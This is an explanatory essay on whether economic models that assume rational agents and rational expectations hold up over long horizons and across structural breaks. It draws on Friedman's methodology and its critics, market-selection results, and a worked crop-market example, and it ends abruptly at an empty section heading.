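# Can economic models that assume rational agents be trusted over long horizons and in a changing world?

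## What rational-agent models assume and where their use is disputed

A rational-agent model is an economic model in which people and firms have consistent preferences and choose the best option available given their beliefs. Central banks use such models to think about interest rates, and governments use them to judge tax and pension reforms or to project incomes decades ahead. Most of the models also assume rational expectations, meaning that agents' forecasts equal, on average, the outcome the model implies. Few economists think this literally describes anyone. Economists disagree about how much harm the false assumptions do, and the disagreement grows as the horizon (how far ahead a forecast or decision extends) lengthens and as the economy changes in kind.

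Rationality is a set of separate assumptions, though critics often attack it as if it were one. A modeller can drop one assumption and keep the rest.

### One saving decision, three assumptions

A couple aged 45 will earn 60,000 a year for twenty years and then live for twenty years on a pension they expect to be 20,000 a year. If we ignore interest and assume they care as much about a year of retirement as about a year of work, how much should they save?

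An economist modeling the couple must first assume that their preferences are consistent. If they prefer spending 40,000 every year to spending 50,000 now and 30,000 later, and prefer that to spending 60,000 now and 20,000 later, they must also prefer the first plan to the third. Models usually also require consistency over time. A couple who resolve every January to start saving next year, then postpone again when next year comes, violate that requirement.

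Assuming that people optimise over time goes further than assuming that their preferences are consistent. Extra spending matters less to the couple the more they already spend, so their best plan is to spend the same amount every year, which means spending 40,000 and saving 20,000 while they work. Many people with consistent preferences do not plan this way and instead save, for example, a tenth of their pay because their parents did.

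The assumption of rational expectations restricts what a couple can believe about their pension. Suppose that the public finances, as the model describes them, will support an average pension of only 12,000. A couple who expect 20,000 can still optimise flawlessly, but they will retire on 32,000 a year instead of the 40,000 they planned. Under rational expectations they would expect 12,000, so they would spend 36,000 and save 24,000 (ignoring any precautionary saving). The pension could still turn out to be 10,000 or 14,000, but their errors would average out to zero, and they could not have predicted them from anything they knew at 45.

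Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, writes out the textbook version of the household's problem. Without the choice of working hours, it is:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_0 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \beta^t U(c_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_t + a_{t+1} = w_t + (1+r_t)\,a_t$$

Here $c_t$ is spending in year $t$, $a_t$ is wealth, $w_t$ is the wage, $r_t$ is the interest rate, and $\beta$ is a number below one that gives later years less weight. $U$ and $\beta$ represent preferences, and the "max" represents optimisation. The $\mathbb{E}$ represents rational expectations because it averages over future wages and interest rates using the model's own probabilities. One can replace those probabilities with the household's actual beliefs without changing the rest of the problem. Moll proposes doing this for beliefs about prices while keeping optimisation.

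John Muth introduced rational expectations in 1961 with a model of a single market, and economists have since defined it in different ways. *Rational Expectations* (Nelson, 1978), an explainer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the idea informally as people using the information they have and tending not to repeat their mistakes. The formal version is stronger. Muth applied it only to averages, and Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott extended it in 1971 to the whole probability distribution, so that agents also have the risks right. Lucas and Prescott argued, in a passage that Moll quotes, that any gap between forecast and actual prices would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible". Much of the later argument is about whether such gaps are readily correctible.

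### DSGE models and the representative agent

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model represents a whole economy made up of firms and households like this one. "Dynamic" means that decisions today depend on the future, though the economist Anton Korinek points out that in practice modellers take it to mean an infinite horizon. "Stochastic" means that random shocks hit the economy, such as shocks to productivity. "General equilibrium" means that the model determines all prices and quantities together. Households' saving becomes firms' capital, and everybody's choices jointly determine the wage and the interest rate. Many versions let prices and wages adjust slowly.

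The simplest versions use a representative agent, a single household that stands for all. Rationality does not require this assumption, which has large effects of its own. If the couple above received an unexpected 1,000 and spread it over forty years, they would spend 25 more a year. A household with no savings and no access to credit may well spend it all at once. If half of all households are in that position, average spending in the first year rises by about 510, some twenty times what the representative couple would spend. Some quite wealthy households also live from pay packet to pay packet, according to work by Greg Kaplan and colleagues cited in Naked Capitalism's *Why Central Bank Models Failed and How to Repair Them* (2016).

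Modeling all households as one also makes rational expectations seem less demanding than they are. In Moll's representative-agent example, the wage depends only on the capital stock and productivity, so a household can forecast wages by forecasting those two numbers. Once households differ, the wage and the interest rate depend on how wealth and income are spread across the population. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage would then have to forecast how everyone's assets will be distributed. Economists struggle to solve that problem even with powerful computers, and Moll thinks it implausible that home buyers solve it.

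When a DSGE model fails, the assumption of rationality is only one possible cause. Brzoza-Brzezina and Suda (2021), two economists at Poland's central bank, answer a critic whose objections include the representative agent, rational behaviour, the absence of financial markets and involuntary unemployment, and the approximation of curved relations with straight lines. Most of these objections are not about rationality, and a modeller could in principle address them without giving up rational expectations.

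### Change that agents can allow for, and change that they cannot

Economic data are often non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties, such as the average or the spread, change over time. Some of these changes follow a rule that agents in a model can know, so non-stationary data can be compatible with rational expectations.

The easiest case is a trend with random steps, in which income grows 2 per cent a year, plus or minus a random amount. Each surprise permanently shifts the path of income, but the best forecast for next year is simply this year's income plus 2 per cent, and a household that uses it will make no systematic error.

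Switches between known regimes with known odds are harder, but still manageable. Farmer, Zha and Waggoner (2009), in *Understanding Markov-Switching Rational Expectations Models*, study economies that switch between regimes with fixed probabilities. Suppose that growth is 3 per cent in good times and zero in bad times, that good times continue into the next year with probability 0.9, and that bad times continue with probability 0.6. A rational household in good times expects growth of 2.7 per cent, because it allows for the one-in-ten chance of a switch. In bad times it expects 1.2 per cent. Its forecast is wrong every year, but its errors average out to zero over time.

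But the odds of switching between regimes have to be right. Farmer and colleagues reproduce an engineering example of a system that is stable in each of its two regimes on its own. The system as a whole is stable if the chance of leaving one regime is 10 per cent a period, but it explodes if that chance is 20 per cent. A household or an economist would need a long record of past switches to tell whether the chance was 10 or 20 per cent.

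Unforeseen structural breaks are another problem. These are lasting changes in the relations that generate the data, and they have no known probabilities. In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon distinguish between a random draw from a known distribution and a shift in the distribution itself. When the average shifts unnoticed, forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction. Their example is British unemployment, which had very different averages in 1860–1914, 1914–1939, 1939–1979 and 1979–2011. The usual statistical remedy is to work with year-to-year changes instead of levels. This turns a trend with random steps into a stationary series, but it does not make an unforeseen break foreseeable.

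Frydman, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty*, connect such breaks to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty, which has no well-founded probabilities. They argue that if breaks do not repeat and follow no probabilistic rule, even an infinitely long run of past data would not reveal the next one. Their model partly addresses this problem by letting a key parameter for company earnings move at any time, by any amount, inside a fixed interval. Investors act on the worst case within the part of the interval that they take seriously. Their expectations remain consistent with the model, but the model yields a set of possible futures without a single set of odds. Somebody still has to choose the interval, and changes outside it remain unforeseen.

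The distinction between regime switches and unforeseen breaks is less sharp than this suggests, because an economist can nearly always redescribe a break afterward as a switch into a regime that the model had left out. Trust in the model should depend on whether it included the regime beforehand, with roughly the right probability.

### Why a long horizon is a difficulty of its own

Even without structural breaks, small errors in growth rates compound over time. If a model overestimates annual growth by one percentage point, its income forecast will be about 2 per cent too high after two years, which few people would notice, but about 64 per cent too high after fifty ($1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$).

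Random variation in growth can hide that error over short periods. Suppose the random part of annual growth has a standard deviation (its typical size) of two percentage points. Random changes partly cancel one another, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of time: about 2 per cent after one year, 4 per cent after four and 14 per cent after fifty. A forecaster who has the average growth rate wrong by one point is off by 1 per cent after one year, 4 per cent after four and 64 per cent after fifty. The error is half the size of the typical random variation after one year, but more than four times its size after fifty. A good short-run record is therefore weak evidence that a model's long-run average is right.

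Feedback is also slow. Nelson argued for rational expectations on the grounds that the economy rewards good forecasts and punishes bad ones. His example was wage bargaining, where a union that misjudged inflation could correct itself in the next contract, within about three years. A couple deciding at 45 how much to save find out at 65 whether they saved enough, and cannot try again. Economists also learn slowly. With the same two-point randomness, they need around sixteen years of data after a one-point shift in average growth to distinguish the new average from chance, and by then the average may have shifted again.

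There are also few past cases to learn from. Knight's definition of risk, as the historian Angus Burgin quotes it, requires that the distribution of outcomes be known for "a group of instances", either by calculation or from past statistics. The British unemployment record provides a very small group, with only three separate fifty-year periods. Longer periods are also more likely to include a break. If one accepts Hendry and Mizon's dates for the breaks, which were chosen with hindsight, only about 6 per cent of three-year windows run across one, while every fifty-year window that begins after 1864 does.

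### The critique, the reply and what "trusted" can mean

Critics argue that these models fail when people most need them. The models assume that expectations are right on average, but an unforeseen break makes them wrong on average until people notice and learn. Hendry and Mizon conclude that the mathematical basis of DSGE models fails when distributions shift substantially. Robert Shiller made a similar complaint on a 2011 panel, transcribed in Hoover and Young's *Rational Expectations* (2013), saying that rational-expectations models "have to assume away the problem of regime change". He added that such a model of the housing market would assume that buyers fit statistical models to house prices, though for years no reliable price index existed. VoxEU's *Dynamic disequilibrium randomness* lists crises that DSGE models did not predict even as possibilities, including the American recession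 of 2008 and Argentina's collapse in 2001. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* summarises John Kay and Mervyn King's argument that the habit of treating all uncertainty as measurable risk has caused policy errors.

Defenders reply that every model idealises, and that critics are asking for something no model provides. Milton Friedman's as-if defence holds that a model may treat people as if they optimised, provided that its predictions hold. On the same panel, Lucas agreed that he had not predicted the failure of Lehman Brothers, but he saw the job as predicting how hundreds of millions of people will respond to a change in taxes or inflation. Rational expectations also stop modellers from picking whatever beliefs produce the result they want. Models with fixed beliefs run into the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated under one policy fail under another because people change their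 behaviour in response. The blog longandvariable, in *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, objects that the argument about breaks applies to DSGE models whose parameters never change, and that other versions exist. In *Estimating time-varying DSGE models using minimum distance methods*, Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues estimated a model with changing parameters on American data and found that many of them had changed substantially.

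That last result helps both sides, I should think most readers will feel.

It shows that a DSGE model can accommodate change once it appears in the data. It also shows that parameters modellers had treated as fixed were changing, and their past drift does not reveal where they will go next. Dale Mortensen, a theorist on the 2011 panel who was not hostile to the approach, said that in a stable world, rational expectations just mean that people learn about their surroundings and apply what they learn. Of unanticipated events, he said, "I don't know how to handle that."

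Whether any of this makes a model untrustworthy depends on what it is used for. The most demanding use is a point forecast, such as income per head in 2075, because an error in average growth compounds over the whole period. Forecasting a range is less demanding. A forecaster can be honest about a distant future by giving a well-calibrated interval, one that contains the outcome as often as stated, but only if the interval allows for structural breaks as well as ordinary shocks.

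A model can get the direction of a policy's effect right despite errors that would ruin either kind of forecast. If the couple learn that their pension will be 12,000 and not 20,000, the model has them save 4,000 more a year. The exact figure depends on all three assumptions, but the prediction that they will save more requires only that they notice the news and care about their old age. Despite their criticism, Hendry and Mizon (2012) make the related point that understanding how an economy works is essential for sound policy advice but not necessarily for accurate forecasts. A simple statistical rule may therefore forecast better than a model that is the better guide to a reform. The predicted direction can still be wrong if a break changes the relation through which the policy works, for example if people stop believing what the government announces about pensions.

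Finally, a model can help people think clearly even if they don't use it to forecast. Nelson's explainer argued that a policy which creates jobs only because workers don't anticipate inflation cannot keep working once inflation has surprised them a few times. One can accept that argument, and use it to question a government's plans, without trusting any model to predict inflation ten years ahead.

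## Philosophical arguments about false assumptions

Most economists who defend a model with false assumptions draw on Milton Friedman's "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). Friedman wrote it eight years before Muth introduced rational expectations, and he mostly had firms in mind, so his argument has to be extended to cover households that forecast a changing economy.

### Friedman's argument

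Friedman thought science aims to correctly predict things nobody has yet observed. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of facts, so agreement with known facts cannot settle which one to use. An economist must deduce something new from a hypothesis and check whether it happens. Friedman added that the new fact must belong to the class of phenomena the hypothesis is meant to explain, so evidence about what managers think when they set cigarette prices does not count against a theory of those prices.

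Friedman denied that critics can test a theory by the realism of its assumptions, separately from its predictions. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes, so every usable theory leaves things out. Leaving out a farmer's costs seems worse than leaving out eye colour, but only because costs affect farmers' decisions more, and economists learn that by comparing predictions made with and without them. On this view, asking whether an assumption is close enough to the truth is the same as asking whether the theory predicts well enough.

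Friedman's best-known illustration is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the equations for the balls' paths, judges the angles exactly and calculates instantly, even though he does none of this. Friedman argued that we trust this hypothesis because a player who couldn't achieve roughly the same result would not be an expert. He thought that firms similarly behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and chose the most profitable output. His reasons were that competition drives out firms that stray far from maximum profit, whatever their managers think they are doing, and that economists had applied the hypothesis to many problems without its predictions being contradicted.

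Friedman's billiard example has a limit that he did not discuss. The player became an expert by hitting thousands of balls on level tables and watching where they went. If the table is tilted by one degree, the hypothesis that he plays as if he knew the equations of motion predicts that he will pot balls immediately. A real player would keep missing on the downhill side until he got used to the slope. Economists who assume rational expectations just after a structural break similarly assume that people already understand how the changed economy works.

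Scholars still argue over what Friedman meant. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, counts 73 uses of "assumption" in the essay, about half in quotation marks, and thinks the essay is less puzzling when read through the sociologist Max Weber's idea of deliberately simplified "ideal types". Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads Friedman as an economist looking for true causes. He points to a 1963 paper in which Friedman and Anna Schwartz say that even if the output of dressmakers' pins had tracked the business cycle for ninety years, they would not believe that pins drive the cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can think how they would do it. Most economists, though, took from the essay the simpler lesson that false assumptions are harmless if the predictions hold, and the best-known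 replies address that view.

### Samuelson, Simon and the used car

Paul Samuelson named this lesson the "F-twist" in 1963 and objected to it on logical grounds. Every statement implies itself, so a theory's assumptions are among its own consequences, and a theory with false assumptions has some false consequences. Samuelson thought that economists should keep the consequences that hold and discard the rest. This is too strict as a rule for all science, since it would condemn every idealisation in physics. But it is a reason not to trust a theory's untested consequences merely because its tested ones hold. For example, a model's forecasts of inflation next quarter and of pension saving in 2070 are different consequences of the same assumptions. Friedman accepted that success at one task gives only some confidence about another, depending on how closely the two are related.

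Herbert Simon, speaking at the same meeting of the American Economic Association, proposed a principle he called continuity of approximation, which holds that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be close to the truth. An economist then has to ask how far off the assumption is and how much that changes the conclusion. The principle can fail, as in the engineering example that Farmer and colleagues reproduce, where a modest error about the odds of switching regimes is enough to mistake an explosive system for a stable one.

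Friedman's own example from physics shows that the same false assumption can do little harm over a short distance and ruin a prediction over a long one. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, works well for a ball dropped 64 feet from a roof, because the fall takes only two seconds and the air hardly slows the ball. The formula also implies that a ball dropped from an aircraft falls the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and is then moving at 800 feet per second, far faster than air resistance lets a baseball fall. Friedman concluded that a theory has to include a statement of where it works, and he insisted that we discover this from its successes and failures, never by inspecting its assumptions. That is reasonable for objects somebody has already dropped, but when we predict the fall of an object nobody has dropped, it helps a great deal to know that the formula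 leaves out air.

In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman compares judging an economic model to buying a used car. The buyer wants a car that will drive safely and cheaply, but a road test is not the only useful evidence, because a mechanic who opens the hood may find a worn part that has not failed yet. The road test covers only that afternoon's roads and weather. Economists who want to use a model in new conditions are in the buyer's position. Hausman uses the term "diagnosis" for finding out why a model succeeds and when it will stop succeeding.

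In *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, the philosopher Marcos Picchio points out that Friedman himself diagnosed a flaw in the Phillips curve, a correlation between low unemployment and high inflation. The curve had a good record in the 1960s, and policymakers hoped to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman objected in 1968 that the curve worked only while people did not expect the inflation. In his account, workers took jobs because they judged the wages by the old level of prices. Once they noticed that prices had risen, they would ask for higher wages, and unemployment would return to its earlier level. He expected the initial effects to last two to five years. In the recession of 1973–75, inflation and unemployment rose together.

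A defender can reply that Friedman broke no rule, since his essay allowed any evidence to suggest a hypothesis, and the data of the 1970s then decided between the two. Some historians also doubt that economists of the 1960s were as naive as this account suggests. But governments had to choose a policy before those data existed. The relation was still predicting well, so the only reason they could find to distrust it was what it assumed about people's beliefs. They had to wait only a few years for the data, but anyone who relies on a forecast for 2075 will have to wait half a century to check it.

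### What kind of assumption is rational expectations?

Musgrave (1981) argues in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* that Friedman was wrong to treat all assumptions alike. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, repeats Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who says this may mean that an unbalanced budget would make no detectable difference (a negligibility assumption), that the theory applies only where the budget balances (a domain assumption), or that this is a first step that the economist will relax later (a heuristic assumption). The first two meanings are incompatible, because limiting a theory to balanced budgets implies that the balance matters.

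Economists have defended rational expectations in each of these ways. Lucas and Prescott treated forecast errors as negligible when they called them "readily correctible". Mortensen limited the theory's domain by tying the assumption to a stable world. Modellers who start with rational expectations and add learning later use the assumption as a heuristic.

If rational expectations is a domain assumption, a good record from stable years is evidence about stable years only. Accurate forecasts from the calm period between the mid-1980s and 2007 would not show how well the model performs after a break, because the theory, understood this way, makes no claim about that. For the same reason, a break would not refute the model, but that does not help someone who has to use it then. Users often cannot tell whether the model still applies, because a shift in average growth takes years to distinguish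 from noise.

A fifty-year forecast will very probably span a break and so fall outside the theory's domain. A version of the negligibility claim could still justify the forecast, namely that people relearn so quickly after each break that the average over fifty years is hardly affected. That claim can be tested, and whether it is true depends on how fast people learn and what they do in the meantime.

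Musgrave also conjectured that an assumption can change its kind under criticism without anyone noticing. An economist might say before a crisis that forecast errors cancel out, after it that the model was meant for normal times, and later that it was only a first approximation. These claims need different evidence. Such a change can also be a sign of progress. Newton first ignored the planets' pull on one another because it was too small to matter, then set about calculating it when astronomers' observations improved.

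Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, adds another kind of assumption, which economists make because they cannot solve the problem without it. Rational expectations partly serves this purpose in simple models, where it saves the modeller from having to find out what people believe. That is a legitimate reason to make an assumption, but it does not help us determine when the results will hold.

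### The defenders' best answer

Nobody has data from the future, so anyone who forecasts beyond the range of past experience relies on some theory. The alternatives to rational expectations are also false, and critics ask for more realistic assumptions without saying how to measure realism. People can depart from rational forecasting in many ways, and a modeller who assumes the wrong departure may end up further from the truth than one who assumes none. David Friedman, in *Economic Methodology*, rejects the charge that the approach of his father, Milton Friedman, amounts to fitting curves. A blindly fitted curve is unlikely to predict facts that did not go into it, and it does worse as time passes. A model that keeps predicting new facts therefore probably captures the factors that matter.

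This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for this particular theory. It also depends on what counts as a new fact. Data for 1995 are new to a model fitted to data up to 1994, but if nothing fundamental has changed, they test the model only under the conditions it was fitted to.

The complaint about measuring realism is right in general, but Simon's principle requires only the size of one error and its effect on one conclusion, not an overall scale of realism. Researchers can often measure errors in expectations by asking people for a forecast and comparing it with the outcome. Friedman thought little of questionnaires and compared asking businessmen how they decide to asking octogenarians the secret of their long lives. That is a fair warning about asking people for their reasons, but a much weaker objection to asking them what inflation they expect next year.

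Another defence, which does not rest on prediction, is that false assumptions can isolate a cause. Caamaño Alegre describes this as the view of the philosopher Uskali Mäki. Johann von Thünen's nineteenth-century model of farming assumes a single city, uniform soil and no outside trade, so distance to market is the main thing left to determine what farmers grow where. The model would predict the fields around a real city badly, but it may be right about the effect of distance.

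Rational-agent models can isolate causes, much as physicists do when they ignore friction. An economist might use one to study how news of a smaller pension affects saving. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright worries that economic models often rest on few general principles and many special assumptions, around sixteen in one model of unemployment in which workers lose their skills. Physicists usually know how to add friction back, but economists often cannot say how a result would change without one of these assumptions.

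### Does competition weed out bad forecasters?

Friedman's appeal to competition matters more than his other examples because it gives a reason to expect as-if behaviour even where nobody has checked for it. Armen Alchian made a similar but more cautious argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol then moves to another road, the travellers stranded there start moving again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no one has changed direction.

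Alchian's travellers look well informed as a group, although none of them knows anything. But competition can only select from the roads that people happened to take, and a firm survives by doing better than its rivals, which may be far from the best it could do. Friedman's argument also has a problem when the petrol moves to another road, because nearly everyone still travelling is then on the wrong one.

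Competition also works differently on households. A firm that misjudges its market loses customers to rivals that judged better, but a couple who misjudge their pension retire on less than they planned and are not replaced by better planners. The argument applies best to financial markets, where people who forecast badly lose money to people who forecast well, so good forecasters eventually own most of the wealth and their beliefs set the prices.

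Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this happens. They studied complete markets, in which people can buy insurance against, or bet on, every possible event. There, whether a trader survives in the long run depends only on the trader's patience and beliefs. In a simple case where each year is independently good or bad, one can give every trader a score:

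$$\kappa_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s \pi(s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_i(s)}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the weight that trader $i$ gives to next year relative to this one, $\pi(s)$ is the true probability of a year of type $s$, and $\pi_i(s)$ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are right and positive for everyone else. The spending share of any trader whose score is below the highest shrinks towards zero.

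Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Ann believes this, Bob thinks a good year has a 60 per cent chance, and they are equally patient. Bob's score is then about 0.02 lower than Ann's. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending and they bet once a year, Bob's spending relative to Ann's halves about every 34 years. With monthly bets it would halve about every three years, but few people bet monthly on whether the economy will grow. Patience can also outweigh accuracy. If Ann weights next year's satisfaction at 0.95 of this year's and Bob weights it at 0.98, Bob's patience gives him an advantage of 0.03 a year. This is larger than the disadvantage from his error, so he ends up with nearly everything.

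Real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells insurance against most of what could happen to a household's income or to a country over forty years. Blume and Easley show that without complete markets, people with accurate beliefs need not end up richer than people with mistaken ones. For example, suppose the couple from the previous section correctly expect a pension of 20,000, while their neighbours, who earn the same and will get the same pension, wrongly expect 12,000. The neighbours save 24,000 a year instead of 20,000, so their mistake leaves them with 480,000 at retirement against the couple's 400,000. Nobody can profit from that mistake, because there is no market in which to bet on pensions.

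Completing the markets would not obviously be an improvement, because bets would then ruin people whose beliefs are wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which restricting trade is better when people hold different beliefs. Selection can also make a market less accurate. If good years have a 50 per cent chance and two traders believe 42 and 60 per cent, their average, 51 per cent, is more accurate than either belief. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market loses this advantage if it eventually leaves all the wealth with the first trader, whose belief is the closer of the two.

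All of this concerns the very long run in a world where probabilities stay fixed. Suppose instead that good years have a 60 per cent chance for thirty years and a 40 per cent chance after that. One group of traders always believes the first figure, another always believes the second, and they start with equal wealth. After thirty typical years, the first group has about eleven times as much wealth as the second. If prices reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, they imply a 58 per cent chance of a good year just as the true chance falls to 40 per cent. Competition has given the most influence over prices to the traders who were right about the past, whose beliefs are now wrong. The second group takes another thirty typical years to catch up.

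Traders who learn would do better than either group. Blume and Easley find that complete markets favour Bayesian learners, who update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, provided they gave the truth some probability at the start. That condition isn't met when a break comes that no one had thought of. Preparing for a break is also expensive while none comes. A trader who sets aside 2 per cent a year for a possible break has, after fifty quiet years, only about 36 per cent of the wealth of an otherwise identical rival who ignored it ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). If the break then comes, the rival loses everything if somebody had sold contracts that pay out when it does, but without such contracts the careful trader has nothing to collect.

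### Which assumption failed?

Neither side can settle the matter just by pointing at a failed forecast. An economist derives a forecast $F$ from rational expectations, $E$, together with many other assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$. If the forecast fails, logic gives only this:

$$(E \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow F, \quad \neg F \;\;\therefore\;\; \neg E \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n$$

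When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but the failure does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments on light, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, claiming that one can always keep a theory by changing something else. For example, if the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, but for a long time astronomers saw no shift. Either Copernicus was wrong or the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. The stars were too far away, but nobody at the time could check their distance separately.

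Karl Popper replied that one can often find the false assumption by changing a single assumption and keeping the rest. If the new set fits the evidence that refuted the old one, the assumption that changed was probably false. He also objected to saving a theory by adding assumptions that have no independent support. When chemists found that metals gain weight on burning, some defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, suggested that it had negative weight. A macroeconomist can similarly explain a past crisis by adding a shock just large enough to produce it, and this addition is equally suspect unless separate evidence shows that the shock occurred.

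Hindriks describes a case in which economists used Popper's method with some success. Robert Solow measured productivity growth as output growth minus the part due to extra labour and capital. He assumed perfect competition, so that firms charge no more than the cost of one extra unit. Measured this way, American productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions, which is odd if productivity reflects technology. Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition. If firms charge 30 per cent above the cost of an extra unit, wages make up 60 per cent of income, and labour grows by 2 per cent in a boom while capital and technology stay the same, output grows by 1.56 per cent. Under Solow's formula, only 1.2 per cent is attributed to labour, and the other 0.36 per cent is counted as productivity growth.

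Hall thus blamed a single assumption, but he had to make others, including that productivity growth is constant apart from random variation. Werner Roeger later avoided the productivity assumption by using a second version of Solow's measure, calculated from prices, which should have equalled the first but did not. Subtracting one from the other removed productivity from the equation, and firms' mark-ups over cost explained more than 90 per cent of the gap. It took several economists and a lucky piece of algebra to find fault with one assumption in a short formula, and a DSGE model has dozens, about shocks, price-setting and the central bank as well as expectations.

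Replacing one assumption at a time can also mislead, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a rise in mortgage rates cuts spending by 1 per cent among the 60 per cent of households that expected it, and has no effect on the spending of the rest. If the two groups spend similar amounts, total spending falls by 0.6 per cent. A modeller who assumes that every household expected the rise, and who estimates the response from past data, will get a response of 0.6 per cent and forecast the fall correctly. A critic who corrects the share to 60 per cent but keeps the estimated response will forecast a fall of 0.36 per cent. The more accurate assumption gives the worse forecast, so the critic may conclude that expectations were never the problem.

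The mistake becomes apparent only when something changes. If the central bank starts announcing its plans and 90 per cent of households expect the next interest rate rise, spending will fall by 0.9 per cent, but the model, despite its perfect record, will still forecast a fall of only 0.6 per cent.

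## Mathematical results on expectations in a changing economy

How badly a rational-expectations model fails after a structural break depends on how people revise their forecasts. Muth's 1961 paper describes a market simple enough to work this out by hand.

### One crop before and after a break

Farmers decide in spring how much to plant, and in autumn they sell the crop for whatever it will fetch. At a price of $p$, buyers want $120 - 2p$ tonnes. Farmers plant as many tonnes as the price they expect, $p^e$, so the price at which buyers take the whole crop is

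$$p = 60 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^e$$

A high forecast leads to a large crop and therefore a low price. If farmers expect 60, they sell at 30, and if they expect 20, they sell at 50. Only a forecast of 40 comes true, and Muth hypothesized that farmers forecast 40 on average. The weather still causes forecast errors (a harvest 6 tonnes above plan lowers the price by 3), but they average out to zero. Nobody in this market faces the enormous calculation that Moll objects to in models with many different households. Muth did not think that farmers solve equations. *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty* quotes him as writing that the "scratch work of entrepreneurs" need not resemble the economist's system.

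Suppose new buyers arrive and demand rises to $150 - 2p$, but nobody tells the farmers. The price becomes $75 - \tfrac{1}{2}p^e$, and the only forecast that comes true is 50.

Farmers who keep using the old model expect a price of 40, plant 40 tonnes and sell them at 55. Their forecast is 15 too low because the equilibrium price has risen by 10 and their small crop pushes the market price up by another 5. They repeat this error every season until they change the model. Farmers who expect last season's price make the same error only once. They then plant 55 tonnes, the price falls to 47.5, and each later swing is half the size of the one before. A modeller who has measured the new demand and assumes rational expectations predicts the new equilibrium price of 50 immediately.

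| Season after the shift | Price if farmers keep forecasting 40 | Price if farmers copy the last price | Price under rational expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 47.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 55 | 51.25 | 50 |
| 4 | 55 | 49.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 50.3 | 50 |

If farmers expect the last price to repeat, a rational-expectations model is off by 5 in the first season after a break. The error then halves each season, adding up to 10 per break. With one break every twenty seasons, the average error is 0.5. The model can therefore predict the tenth season after a break better than the first, as long as farmers adjust and nothing else changes in the meantime. If farmers never adjust, the error stays at 5.

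Copying the last price works here because farmers respond weakly to price. Suppose they plant $3p^e - 80$ tonnes instead, which is still 40 tonnes when they expect a price of 40. After the same rise in demand, the equilibrium price is 46, but if farmers copy the last price, the successive prices are 55, 32.5, 66.25 and 15.6. Farmers would abandon a rule that failed like this, and Muth's hypothesis doesn't explain how they would learn what to do instead.

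### The law of iterated expectations

Muth's farmers look one season ahead, while households in a DSGE model look ahead forever. Economists link the households' forecasts for different years with the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, the forecast a household expects to make tomorrow equals the forecast it makes today of the same quantity.

Suppose a grain merchant thinks in spring that a dry summer and a wet summer are equally likely, and that grain will cost 60 after a dry one and 40 after a wet one. She forecasts 50. By August she will have changed her forecast to 60 or 40, but in spring she expects her August forecast to be 50 on average. If she expected it to be higher, she ought to raise her forecast now.

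Write $y$ for the price and $z$ for the summer's weather. The average of her August forecasts is

$$\sum_z P(z) \sum_y y\,P(y \mid z) \;=\; \sum_y y \sum_z P(y,z) \;=\; \sum_y y\,P(y)$$

The first step multiplies the chance of a kind of summer by the chance of a price given that summer to get the chance of both. That works only if both chances come from the same distribution. Suppose the weather pattern shifts between spring and August, so that the chance of a dry summer becomes 80 per cent. The August forecasts will then average 56, which the merchant could not have expected from what she knew in spring.

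Economists use the law whenever they turn a chain of one-year decisions into a long plan. An investor will pay for a share what she expects to get from next year's dividend $D$ and resale price $S$, discounted by a factor $\delta$:

$$S_t = \delta\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[D_{t+1} + S_{t+1}\right]$$

Next year's price depends in the same way on what buyers will expect next year, so today's price contains a forecast of a forecast. The law lets economists replace it with a single forecast. Repeating this for every later year gives the textbook result that a share is worth the discounted sum of all the future dividends investors now expect. Solving the household saving problem in a DSGE model relies on the same step.

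### What fails when a distribution shifts

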